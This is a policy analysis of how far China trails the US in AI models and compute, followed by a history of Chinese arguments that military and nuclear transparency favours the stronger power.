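# Does China's Argument That Transparency Favours the Stronger Power Apply to Artificial Intelligence?

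## What is being asked, and how far behind is China in AI?

Military transparency means that a state publishes what armed forces it has and what it intends to do with them. Governments that promote it usually argue that it prevents wars that start from exaggerated fears. Chinese officials and scholars have been more sceptical for decades. They argue that disclosing military capabilities helps the stronger state, which can safely let others see its strength, and harms the weaker one by exposing its shortages and hiding places to the rival best able to exploit them. This report calls this the weaker-side argument.

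It is hard to say whether China is the weaker power in artificial intelligence. Its best models are only months behind the best American ones, but it has about a tenth of America's computing power, perhaps less. The argument that transparency hurts the weaker side, which was developed with missiles in mind, would give China a reason to keep quiet about its chips but hardly any reason to do so about its models.

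The argument leaves room for some kinds of openness. Transparency of intentions means stating policies and purposes without giving numbers or locations, as China does when it pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. Transparency of capabilities means giving the numbers, locations, quality or performance of what one has, and a count of China's warheads would be an example. Similarly, a small grocer can promise a larger competitor that he will never be the first to cut prices, but if he also hands over his account books, the competitor learns how many weeks of a price war he could survive.

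In the military setting, first-strike uncertainty is an attacker's doubt that it could destroy all of a state's nuclear weapons before that state fires any back. Verification is checking, by inspection, monitoring or technical means, that a state keeps an agreement. This is hard to do without some transparency of capabilities.

In AI, compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models, and also the amount of calculation they supply. The model gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, in test scores or in months. The compute gap is how much less computing power China has than the United States. Part of the compute gap comes from American export controls, which are government limits on selling or transferring goods and technology abroad.

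### The model gap

Evaluators measure the model gap in months by finding the first American model that did as well as a given Chinese model and counting the time between the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of that index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

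In spring 2026 the US government's own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine tests, two of them withheld from developers so that no model could have trained on the answers. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lowered the estimate to about six months. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

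Both Chinese models have open weights, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and change the models. CAISI could therefore download and test them on its own servers. For GLM-5.2, it combined the results using item response theory, a technique from exam design that places test-takers and questions on a common scale. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task.

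A single figure in months does not show how widely the underlying results vary. Some of those results are given below as scores in per cent. GPT-5.5 is a publicly available OpenAI model, and Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic gave only to selected cyber defenders.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
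| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Every model scores near the maximum on the mathematics test, so we can learn little from the near-tie. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, the American models score almost twice as high as the Chinese one. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it on PortBench as well below the older Opus 4.6.

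There is reason to be wary of gaps quoted in per cent, because a 3% gap can be trivial or large depending on how much room the test leaves for higher scores. Caixin Global (2026), in *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The state-owned China Daily (2026), in *China narrowing AI gap with US*, put the gap at about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

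Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, cast doubt on earlier estimates of how far China lagged. It came third on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models*, by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). It also came first in a coding ranking. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in a lag of six to 12 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, noted that Fable 5 was 37 days old and GPT-5.6 Sol seven days old when K3 came out. The blogger doubted that the lag had really shrunk to weeks, as those dates would suggest, and a week after K3's release two government evaluators gave grounds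 for that doubt.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 on 41 exploit-building tasks for *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 never achieved the most severe result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest American models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The evaluators based K3's overall cyber rating on a single benchmark and gave it a wide margin of error, but the shortfall is large, and a general index does not show it.

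Much of the newer measurement also concerns cyber skills. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed American models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models of early and mid 2025. Writing for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer Z.ai, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, released in August, could build complete exploits unaided. Mythos Preview could do so when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lag no longer holds in cybersecurity. Yet Barry, using Epoch AI's data, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind.

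These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counted the six to seven months back from late October, to March or April. Anthropic's staff counted five months back from the end of September, to April. Some of the disagreement over whether China is still six months behind may come from measuring the gap on different dates.

For general ability, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points. This gap is a tolerable proxy for China's lag behind America, because CAISI judged China's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. How many months eight points represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI measured its pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which would make eight points about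 seven months. But the frontier has sped up. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, five points above the previous record. At that pace, eight points is roughly five months. Four to eight months seems a fair range for 2026 as a whole.

All of this concerns models that outsiders can test. Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the gap may be widening, because the United States "has many models that they have not released" (*Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, eWeek, 2026). According to another account of his view, the gap in both performance and compute may not have narrowed. Tang had no access to the unreleased American models, so this is an informed guess.

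CAISI was able to test one withheld American model, Mythos Preview. It beat the public GPT-5.5 by two points on PortBench and by more than 16 on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 did better on a set of hacking puzzles. The unreleased model therefore widened the gap with China, mainly in the skill ExploitBench tests. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) mentions Chinese discussions about limiting foreign access to them. The effect on the gap depends on how much more one side is withholding than the other. American companies are probably withholding more, because they have far more compute for experiments, but nobody outside the companies can say how many months this adds to their lead.

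### The compute gap

The most quoted figure for the compute gap comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of American compute and that this puts it two years behind. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) takes the remark from a text on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The figure is a round number, and a founder speaking to investors has some reason to emphasise a shortage that money might ease. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a looser figure at the January conference, saying that American labs work with 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones.

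Spending is a second measure of the gap. Cheung and Wang cite a US congressional commission's figures for AI spending in 2025, which were at least $350 billion for the four largest American technology companies and under $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts combined. The gap may be growing. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told Congress that the big four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

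Independent researchers have tried to count the hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to assess one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, and compares it with the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and finds that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

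Put on a common footing, the figures look like this.

| What the figure compares | Chinese amount as a share of the American | Source |
|---|---|---|
| National compute, Liang's statement | 5% | Cheung and Wang |
| Compute of leading labs, Lin's statement | 1–10% | eWeek |
| AI spending of the largest technology companies, 2025 | at most about 11% | Cheung and Wang |
| AI compute by country of arrival, since 2022 | about 14% | Bogaart and colleagues |
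| One leading data centre against another | about 7% | Cottier and Bye |
| Huawei's output against Nvidia's | about 4% | Somala and Bye |

The rows measure different things. Only the first and fourth try to compare whole countries, and they differ by a factor of almost three. Some of that difference arises because American companies also run data centres in third countries. But even if every chip outside China counted as American, China would have 10 parts to America's 90, or 11% as much, which is still twice Liang's figure. Either he exaggerated or he meant something narrower, such as the compute that AI labs can get for their largest training runs. The spending row probably makes China look stronger than it is, because its money buys weaker chips. Liang said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. The Huawei row makes China look weaker than it is, since Huawei is only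 one of several suppliers to the Chinese market, while Nvidia sells to the whole world.

Liang's "two years" fits the higher estimate better than his own 5%. According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a country with a seventh of American compute would need a little over two years to reach today's American level, and a country with a twentieth would need more than three. This rough calculation assumes that Chinese capacity grows as fast as the world's. The serious national estimates fall between a twentieth and a seventh, and no source puts China close to half.

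### How a country can be near in one and far in the other

China can be only months behind in model scores while having a small fraction of American compute. A model's score depends on one training run and the work that led up to it, and even a twentieth of American compute is enough for a very large run. In Epoch AI's data, scores follow the size of the run only loosely. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and it scored 145 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi and scored 150. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used over 100 times as much as Kimi and scored 147. Epoch AI labels both American compute figures speculative, but errors would have to be enormous to change this pattern.

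Chinese labs get more out of each chip partly because they have to. Chan describes the main techniques. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters on any given piece of text. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the computation needed to relate each word to all the words before it. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with less precision (four bits each, in some Chinese models), which saves memory and computation but can reduce quality. American labs also use such methods and can read the Chinese papers, so efficiency helps China keep up but doesn't give it a lasting advantage.

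Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also helps the follower by letting it skip much of the costly trial and error that produced the stronger model. The House committees argue that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models this way. Chan also wants the practice stopped, but thinks it can improve a model only so much and points to original Chinese research that American scientists recognise. On either view, distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it is better suited to staying a few months behind than to getting ahead.

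Chinese labs also use hardware outside China. Chinese practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that training leading models still relies largely on advanced Nvidia chips, which the labs reach through partners abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade site relaying the *South China Morning Post*, put this foreign cloud access at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). A count of chips inside China misses all of this access. Chan also points to smuggled chips.

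The small gap between American and Chinese models therefore depends on supports that Washington can try to remove. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the US government and American labs moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once in November 2026. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China might lag by nine months as a result. That forecast is only slightly outside the range that evaluators had already measured that year.

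### Why the compute gap may matter more than a test score

A benchmark score measures what one copy of a model can do on a fixed set of questions. Using the model at scale also requires enough hardware to run many copies, especially for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent occupies hardware for as long as it works. If two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times the compute could run about ten times as many agents, or run each one for ten times as long.

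More compute can also make up for a weaker model. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the best public models did so in six or seven. An attacker with spare hardware can run the weaker model many more times. Researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could break into recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Doing the same to thousands of programs takes a great deal of compute as well as a good model. Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by linking thousands of them into one system. Graylin and colleagues judge this a workable way to speed up training but much less effective at lowering the cost of running a model, so it is of limited help for attacks like these.

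The shortage of compute also slows research, because new methods come from experiments, many of which fail, and each one uses compute that could have served customers. Lin complained that American labs devote extensive resources to next-generation research while in China "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". If he is right, the shortage does little harm to this year's scores but more to the models of two or three years from now. The speakers at that conference put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%.

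Not everybody there agreed. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could well be Chinese, and pointed to electric cars, where Chinese firms quickly became leaders. Chan raises a different objection: he thinks Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI first than about putting cheap, good-enough models into factories, hospitals and government offices. How much the compute gap weakens China then depends on which uses of AI turn out to be most valuable. If most of the value comes from automated research and very large numbers of agents, a country with a tenth of the compute is much weaker, however well its models score on benchmarks.

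## Why has China argued that transparency favours the stronger power?

China's argument that transparency favours the stronger power grew out of a long dispute over its defence budget and nuclear arsenal. Foreign governments asked for figures, and Chinese officers, diplomats and scholars explained why a weaker power should not supply them. According to Elizabeth Economy's *China's Growing Transparency*, American policymakers argued that trust is hard to build without transparency.

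### The Chinese statements, 2007 to 2025

In autumn 2007 China agreed to report its military budget to the United Nations and to resume sending data to the UN's register of conventional arms. Luo Yuan, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), welcomed both steps and explained why openness had limits. In *China to increase military transparency*, Luo (2007) called transparency "relative and not absolute" and pointed out that the American and British militaries also have strict rules on what their people may reveal. He argued that no universal standard is possible while some countries are rich and others poor. In his account, rich countries use transparency to "brandish military power and deter others", while poor ones protect themselves by staying vague. Although Luo compared rich and poor countries rather than strong and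 weak ones, wealth matters to his argument only because it pays for armed forces.

Luo proposed five principles. Disclosure should be voluntary and gradual, all parties should disclose at the same time, the big military powers should take the lead, and intentions should be disclosed before other matters. Simultaneous disclosure and leadership by the big powers seem to conflict. Luo seems to have cared more about the big powers going first, since he wanted them to begin with pledges like China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

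Lu Yin, a researcher at the PLA's National Defense University, argued in 2009 that transparency "is in favor of the strong, as deterrence", and that stronger countries therefore use it to pressure or even bully weaker ones (quoted in Kardon, 2010, *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*).

Language partly explains why a Chinese argument about deterrence can turn so quickly into one about bullying. Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, explains that *weishe*, the Chinese translation of "deterrence", means coercion. Chinese experts also see no clear line, at least in small conflicts, between a threat that prevents an attack and a threat that extracts a concession. On that view, a strong state that displays its arsenal is already putting pressure on its neighbours.

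Soon afterwards, on 3 May 2010, the United States announced that it had held 5,113 nuclear warheads in September 2009, 84% fewer than in 1967. Teng (2010) reported in *Transparency Conceals Fear* that many analysts saw this as an attempt to press China and others to publish their own numbers. The announcement put the United States at very little risk, because no attacker could hope to destroy an arsenal of that size in a single attack.

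A research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, a think-tank under the foreign ministry, set out the argument in Beijing Review (2012), an official English-language weekly. The fellow argued that strong countries deter others by revealing their capabilities, while weak ones become more vulnerable when they reveal their limited resources, so the same standard should not apply to both. China's nuclear force is small, and the fellow wrote that publicity would "undoubtedly invalidate that deterrent".

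The fellow also recalled that the United States had developed its F-117 stealth fighter in secret. The fellow's point was that everyone hides something, but the example also complicates the argument. If disclosure always helped the strong, the United States would have shown off the F-117 from the start. A strong state gains by displaying forces too numerous to destroy, but it has as much reason as anyone to hide a new design that an opponent could learn to counter.

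Fu Cong, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, applied the argument to warhead numbers in an October 2020 interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The ministry published it as *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020). Fu divided nuclear transparency into doctrine and numbers. He considered China the most open nuclear state on doctrine because its no-first-use pledge is unconditional. But he thought China needed some ambiguity about numbers because its force was very small, while the United States had about 6,000 warheads, refused to make the same pledge, was building missile defences and was talking about putting intermediate-range missiles near China.

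Fu presented this as a kind of bargain, in which a country that is open about its doctrine should not also have to disclose how many weapons it has. The military reasoning is sound. A state that keeps a promise never to strike first can use only the weapons that survive an attack, so anything that makes those weapons easier to find hurts it more than it hurts a state that might strike first.

The latest official text is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper that China's State Council Information Office published in November 2025. In it, the government says nuclear transparency should help build mutual trust, take account of each country's security, be voluntary, and suit national conditions. It considers transparency about intentions and policies the most useful kind for now, and offers its no-first-use pledge as its main contribution.

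The passage on transparency does not mention weakness. The closest the government comes is two paragraphs later, where it cites "vast differences" between nuclear states' forces, policies and surroundings as a reason why no single measure for reducing nuclear risks could suit them all. This position is more durable than the weaker-side argument, because a country that becomes strong can no longer use weakness to justify secrecy but can still cite its national conditions.

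Chinese writers had used both justifications for years. In 2011 Luo called military transparency a domestic affair in which other states have no right to intervene. In his 2007 article, he explained that China stopped reporting to the UN arms register in the 1990s because another country had begun listing its arms exports to Taiwan there. That dispute was about sovereignty, not about protecting a weak force.

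Not everyone in China treated openness as a danger. China Daily's *Military transparency* (2006) described it as the most effective antidote to suspicion and rumour. Yang (2007) was a researcher in the missile force, the part of the PLA with the most to hide, but stressed the value of trust between armed forces in *More transparency will benefit the PLA*. The article appeared a month before Luo's, in the same newspaper.

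### Three claims that the argument combines

The Chinese statements combine three claims, and a reader could accept one of them without the others.

One claim is that disclosure makes a small force easier to destroy. This applies to details such as how many missiles there are, where they are and how long they take to launch. The total defence budget would hardly help an attacker, which may be why China could report its budget to the UN and still refuse to disclose how many warheads it has.

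The fear of exposing weakness also extends beyond missiles. Li describes a widespread Chinese belief that lagging in technology invites attack, and traces it to the First Opium War of 1839. If that belief is right, a country can endanger itself just by revealing which important technologies it lacks.

Another claim is that a strong state threatens its rivals by disclosing how large its force is. This is a complaint about how strong states behave, and by itself it gives a weak state no reason for secrecy. The claim is also easy to overstate, because rivals usually know a good deal about a large arsenal already and the announcement adds only a little to the pressure on them. China would have faced the same 5,113 American warheads if Washington had kept the number secret.

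Chinese writers conclude from these two claims that equal rules have unequal effects. If both sides publish the same table of numbers and locations, the strong side impresses its rival, while the weak side helps its rival to aim. This doesn't mean the weak side should publish nothing, because the rules could also be unequal, with the strong side disclosing more, or earlier, as Luo wanted.

### How secrecy protects a small force

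Wu Riqiang, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, gives the fullest defence of the claim about survival. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu (2013) starts from the observation that China could not reliably hit back after a nuclear attack, by the standards that American and Soviet strategists applied to each other in the Cold War. Wu then asks what deterred anybody from attacking it.

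Those strategists wanted assured retaliation, meaning that some weapons would survive even a surprise attack on forces at their normal level of alert. Wu lists four ways to get it: building a very large number of weapons, keeping at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times, keeping missiles in silos ready to launch on warning of an attack, or keeping mobile missiles moving at random. China did none of these in 2013. It had about 240 warheads, and its submarines were noisy. In peacetime its mobile missiles stayed in underground facilities, with most of the warheads stored elsewhere.

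China instead had first-strike uncertainty, which Wu expresses as the probability of retaliation. This uncertainty arises mainly because the attacker may not know exactly how many weapons there are or where they are. Some weapons are also hard to hit even if found, because they sit deep underground or behind a mountain.

Concealment makes missiles harder to find, and it leaves the attacker unsure of having found them all, even when it has. Mobility adds to both effects. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and Wu cites a study that found no evidence that the strikes destroyed a single launcher. He warns against reading too much into this, because American intelligence watches China's missiles far more closely than it watched Iraq's.

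China's mobile missiles are also more vulnerable than their mobility suggests. The DF-21, a medium-range missile, travels with a string of support vehicles that make it easier to spot. Chinese missiles can fire only from sites that engineers have already surveyed, so an attacker who knew all of these sites could in theory prevent a launch without finding a single missile. A list of locations is therefore about the most damaging thing a government with such a force could publish.

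Under their arms-reduction treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the numbers, coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic forces, and promised not to hide them from each other's satellites. Wu remarks that anyone could see the American and Soviet silos on Google Earth, while China's were invisible there (though not necessarily to American spy satellites). Each superpower could accept the risk of disclosure because it had thousands of warheads, as well as submarines whose positions at sea a list of silos would not reveal.

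If an attacker destroys each missile with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* missiles survives is 1 − *p*ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.95 while the missiles are hidden and 0.99 once the attacker knows where they are.

| Missiles | Chance of destroying each one | Average number surviving | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
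| 20, hidden | 0.95 | 1 | 64% |
| 20, disclosed | 0.99 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 300, hidden | 0.95 | 15 | over 99.9% |
| 300, disclosed | 0.99 | 3 | 95% |

Twenty missiles is a realistic force size, because Hui Zhang's *A Discussion of China's Nuclear Transparency Options*, written soon after 2000, put the number of Chinese missiles able to reach the United States at about 20. Disclosure would cut such a force's chance of hitting back from 64% to about 18%, which is as harmful as losing 16 of the missiles and keeping the other four hidden. The owner would need about 100 disclosed missiles to get back to 64%. An owner of 300 could publish every location and still be almost sure of hitting back.

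However, the assumption of independence makes the large force look safer than it is. If all the missiles report their positions over one radio network and the attacker is listening to it, the attacker will probably find either nearly all of them or hardly any. In the extreme case, where either all the missiles survive or none do, a force of 300 is no safer than a force of 20.

Unlike publishing missiles' locations, publishing only their total number can sometimes discourage an attack. Suppose an attacker has found 20 missiles and suspects there may be more. If the owner announces that it has 30, the attacker learns that it has missed ten and has more reason to hold back. If the owner announces 20, the attacker's doubt disappears. A truthful total is therefore most harmful when the rival has already found nearly everything. The owner seldom knows how many the rival has found, so a cautious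 government will keep the total secret.

### How much uncertainty is enough?

Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, once guessed that a 5% chance of American retaliation would be enough to deter the Russians. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, gave small risks much less weight. They argued in 2006 that the United States could destroy China's nuclear forces in a first strike. *Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (Blair and Yali, 2006) reports their view that the chance of failure would not by itself keep American leaders from trying such a strike. A Pentagon official denied that the United States was pursuing a first-strike strategy.

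Wu thinks that Lieber and Press wrongly assume perfect American intelligence, but also that a little uncertainty may not be enough to deter. To find out how much uncertainty is needed, he looked at when foreign governments began to believe that China could retaliate.

In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border and the Soviet leadership seriously considered a nuclear attack. China had a couple of H-6 bombers, which a Chinese marshal called clumsy and slow, and a small number of DF-2 missiles, which crews had to fire within hours of fuelling. Wu concludes that neither side thought China could retaliate with these weapons. Hiding them had therefore not been enough to deter the Soviet Union. Premier Zhou Enlai did not mention nuclear weapons when he told the Soviet premier that China would resist to the end, and on Wu's account the prospect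 of an endless guerrilla war restrained Moscow.

By 1974 American intelligence believed that China had "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union. By then China had deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile with a range of 2,650 kilometres. It had only about 25 of them, and each took at least four hours to prepare for launch.

Chinese leaders were less confident. In the mid-1970s very few of their missile regiments could launch a missile without help from outside technicians, and Wu dates the leaders' confidence to about 1984, when the missile force went on combat duty. For ten years, foreign governments believed in a capability that Chinese leaders doubted. Foreign analysts could see that China had deployed the missiles but had no good way of telling whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the crews could.

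This episode is the best historical evidence for the weaker-side argument. Secrecy hid the force's poor quality more than its location. Moscow would have learned from an honest readiness report in 1975 that most of the regiments facing it could not fire on their own. The evidence is incomplete, though, because Wu had no internal Soviet estimates and had to rely on a later article by a Russian military professor. China's new relationship with the United States after 1972 may also have discouraged a Soviet attack, whatever Moscow thought of the DF-3.

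Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, tested China's position with a simplified nuclear exchange model, which calculates how much of a country's force would survive a first strike and be able to hit back. The attacker was the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three years, including 1984, when its leaders had become confident.

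Wu infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. He pointed out in 2013 that China could have improved its odds of retaliating by putting its missiles on alert, but that its leaders chose not to because they put political control of the weapons first. This partly answers the objection that China accepted poor odds because it couldn't afford better ones. Either way, China's odds are so low that it can't let transparency reduce them much.

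### Does secrecy provoke worst-case estimates?

The main objection to the weaker-side argument is that secrecy can lead a state's rivals to become stronger. When a state hides how many weapons it has, its rivals have to guess, and military planners tend to guess high. They may then build more weapons than they would have if they had known the true number.

High guesses about the size of China's arsenal are common. Wu mentions an American professor, Phillip Karber, and a Russian general, Viktor Yesin, who both argued that China had thousands of warheads. Wu calls this baseless and calculates his own figure from outside estimates of China's nuclear material. If a warhead needs 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, China's stocks would be enough for 450 to 640 warheads. After allowing for a reserve, he estimates 200 to 300. He had to use outside estimates because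 China doesn't publish the size of its stocks, even though an official figure would refute Karber most convincingly.

Kommersant's correspondent told Fu Cong that American officials had spoken of 1,000 Chinese warheads, and that China's ambiguity allowed them to claim its arsenal was growing fast. Fu replied that the Pentagon's own report put the number in the low 200s, that every nuclear state was modernising, and that China would keep its arsenal to the minimum its security required. He would not confirm any figure, but he needed one to argue that China's arsenal was far too small for it to join arms talks with the United States and Russia, so he used the Pentagon's estimate.

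Luo had given a blunter reply in 2007, saying that some critics will never be satisfied, however much China tells them. This has some merit, because a rival who suspects bad faith can dismiss any published figure as incomplete unless inspectors can check it. But inspectors need to know where weapons are, and location is what a small force most needs to hide. The disclosure most likely to calm a suspicious rival is therefore also the most dangerous for the weaker side. Zhou (2013), in *Military transparency comes with trust*, concluded that trust has to come first, because nobody makes a "confession" to possible enemies. But if Americans won't trust China until it is transparent, neither side has a reason to begin.

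Wu welcomes high estimates because he thinks both sides will be cautious if each overestimates the other's ability to retaliate while knowing the limits of its own. The research fellow in Beijing Review made a similar point with a story from a classic Chinese novel, in which Zhuge Liang saves an undefended city by making the enemy suspect an ambush.

This is a good account of how to survive a crisis but a weaker one of the years that follow, when the enemy can come back with a larger army. Wu himself worries about American missile defences, which reduce China's confidence that it could retaliate. He also complains about Karber's overestimate, so he can hardly praise overestimates in general. He could think that the ideal overestimate is large enough to deter but too small to cause alarm, but China has no way of keeping foreign estimates at that level.

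Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that secrecy leads the rival to build missile defences it would not otherwise have built. If these stop half of the missiles that survive the first strike, the chance that at least one of the 20 hidden missiles gets through falls from 64% to 40%. The defences would have to stop four out of five surviving missiles to reduce that chance to 18%, the same as under disclosure. So a state with a small force may be right to hide it even if this provokes a considerable response. But the rival may also respond with better satellites, which make hidden missiles easier to find, and both sides have to pay for the arms race.

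Chinese officials would say that transparency about intentions can allay these fears. Luo argued that a threat requires both intention and capability, so a country with no hostile intentions threatens nobody. Foreign planners focus on capability instead, because a government can drop a pledge in a day but needs years to build a missile force. China's policy statements have therefore not reassured them as Beijing expects. After six decades of Chinese no-first-use pledges, *Adapting US strategy to account for China's transformation into a peer nuclear power* (Shullman, Culver and colleagues, 2024) still described uncertainty about the intentions behind China's nuclear build-up as a major challenge for the United States and its allies.

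### Chinese proposals for partial openness

Some Chinese experts have looked for disclosures that would reassure others without exposing China's missiles. In his paper on transparency options, Zhang accepts that openness can reduce suspicion but can also help an attacker, and he concludes that China always has to balance the two. He then considers, item by item, what China could disclose.

He thought that China could open to inspection the plants that had made its plutonium and enriched uranium, as part of a treaty banning further production for weapons. Much of the checking would not need inspectors on the ground. A commercial satellite picture from February 2000 clearly showed the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, with a main building about 600 metres long. If the plant's cooling tower gave off no vapour plume, that would indicate the plant had shut down. At the Jiuquan plutonium complex, inspectors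 could take samples without learning how much plutonium China had made, as long as they did not measure the total amounts of two radioactive by-products in the waste.

Zhang expected China to refuse to declare its total stock of nuclear material, which would reveal the maximum number of warheads it could have. In his account, China's deterrent rested on "quantitative ambiguity", meaning that an attacker would not know how many warheads China had. But he suggested that China could promise not to build above its current level while the United States and Russia made cuts. This would limit the arsenal without revealing its size, although nobody could verify the promise without knowing the starting number.

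He did not expect the secrecy about numbers to last for ever. Once China had mobile long-range missiles and better submarines, its deterrent would depend mainly on an attacker not knowing where the weapons were, so China could worry less about others knowing how many it had.

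## Did China disclose more as its forces grew stronger?

If transparency helps the strong and hurts the weak, a state should disclose more as it grows stronger. In September 2010 Isaac Kardon thought this was beginning to happen in China. He argued that the PLA had been wary of openness when its forces were weaker, and that by the same reasoning it should now favour openness because they had improved. He expected further improvements to bring more transparency over time.

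He had some grounds for this. In January 2010 China tested a missile interceptor and deliberately publicised the test. In July the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, printed an editorial headed "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence". Chinese writers had usually treated deterrence by display as something bullies do, but this one recommended it. Others argued that Chinese citizens had a right to know how the military spent its money, a reason for openness that has little to do with foreign rivals.

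Kardon also saw that China preferred displaying its forces to publishing data about them. The PLA showed 52 new weapons systems at its parade in October 2009, and the defence ministry described the parade as a step towards transparency. Luo Yuan, the PLA researcher, said that China practises transparency through exercises and parades, while the United States does so through wars. But spectators at a parade learn only that a missile exists, not how many there are or whether the crews can fire them. Kardon suspected that this limit was part of a parade's appeal, since a realistic exercise announced in advance might fail in public.

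### What China has shown

China's reporting of its military spending has improved, though unevenly. The government says it reports this spending to the United Nations every year. According to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the UN has Chinese reports for only eight of the 19 years from 2006 to 2024, and for none between 2009 and 2016. China did not publish a breakdown for 2010 to 2017 until 2019.

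The official budget has also moved closer to outside estimates. In 2002 the Pentagon thought that China might be spending more than four times its official budget, and by 2025 it estimated that spending was 32 to 63% above the official figure. This is the best support for Kardon's prediction, although revealing a budget total does China little harm.

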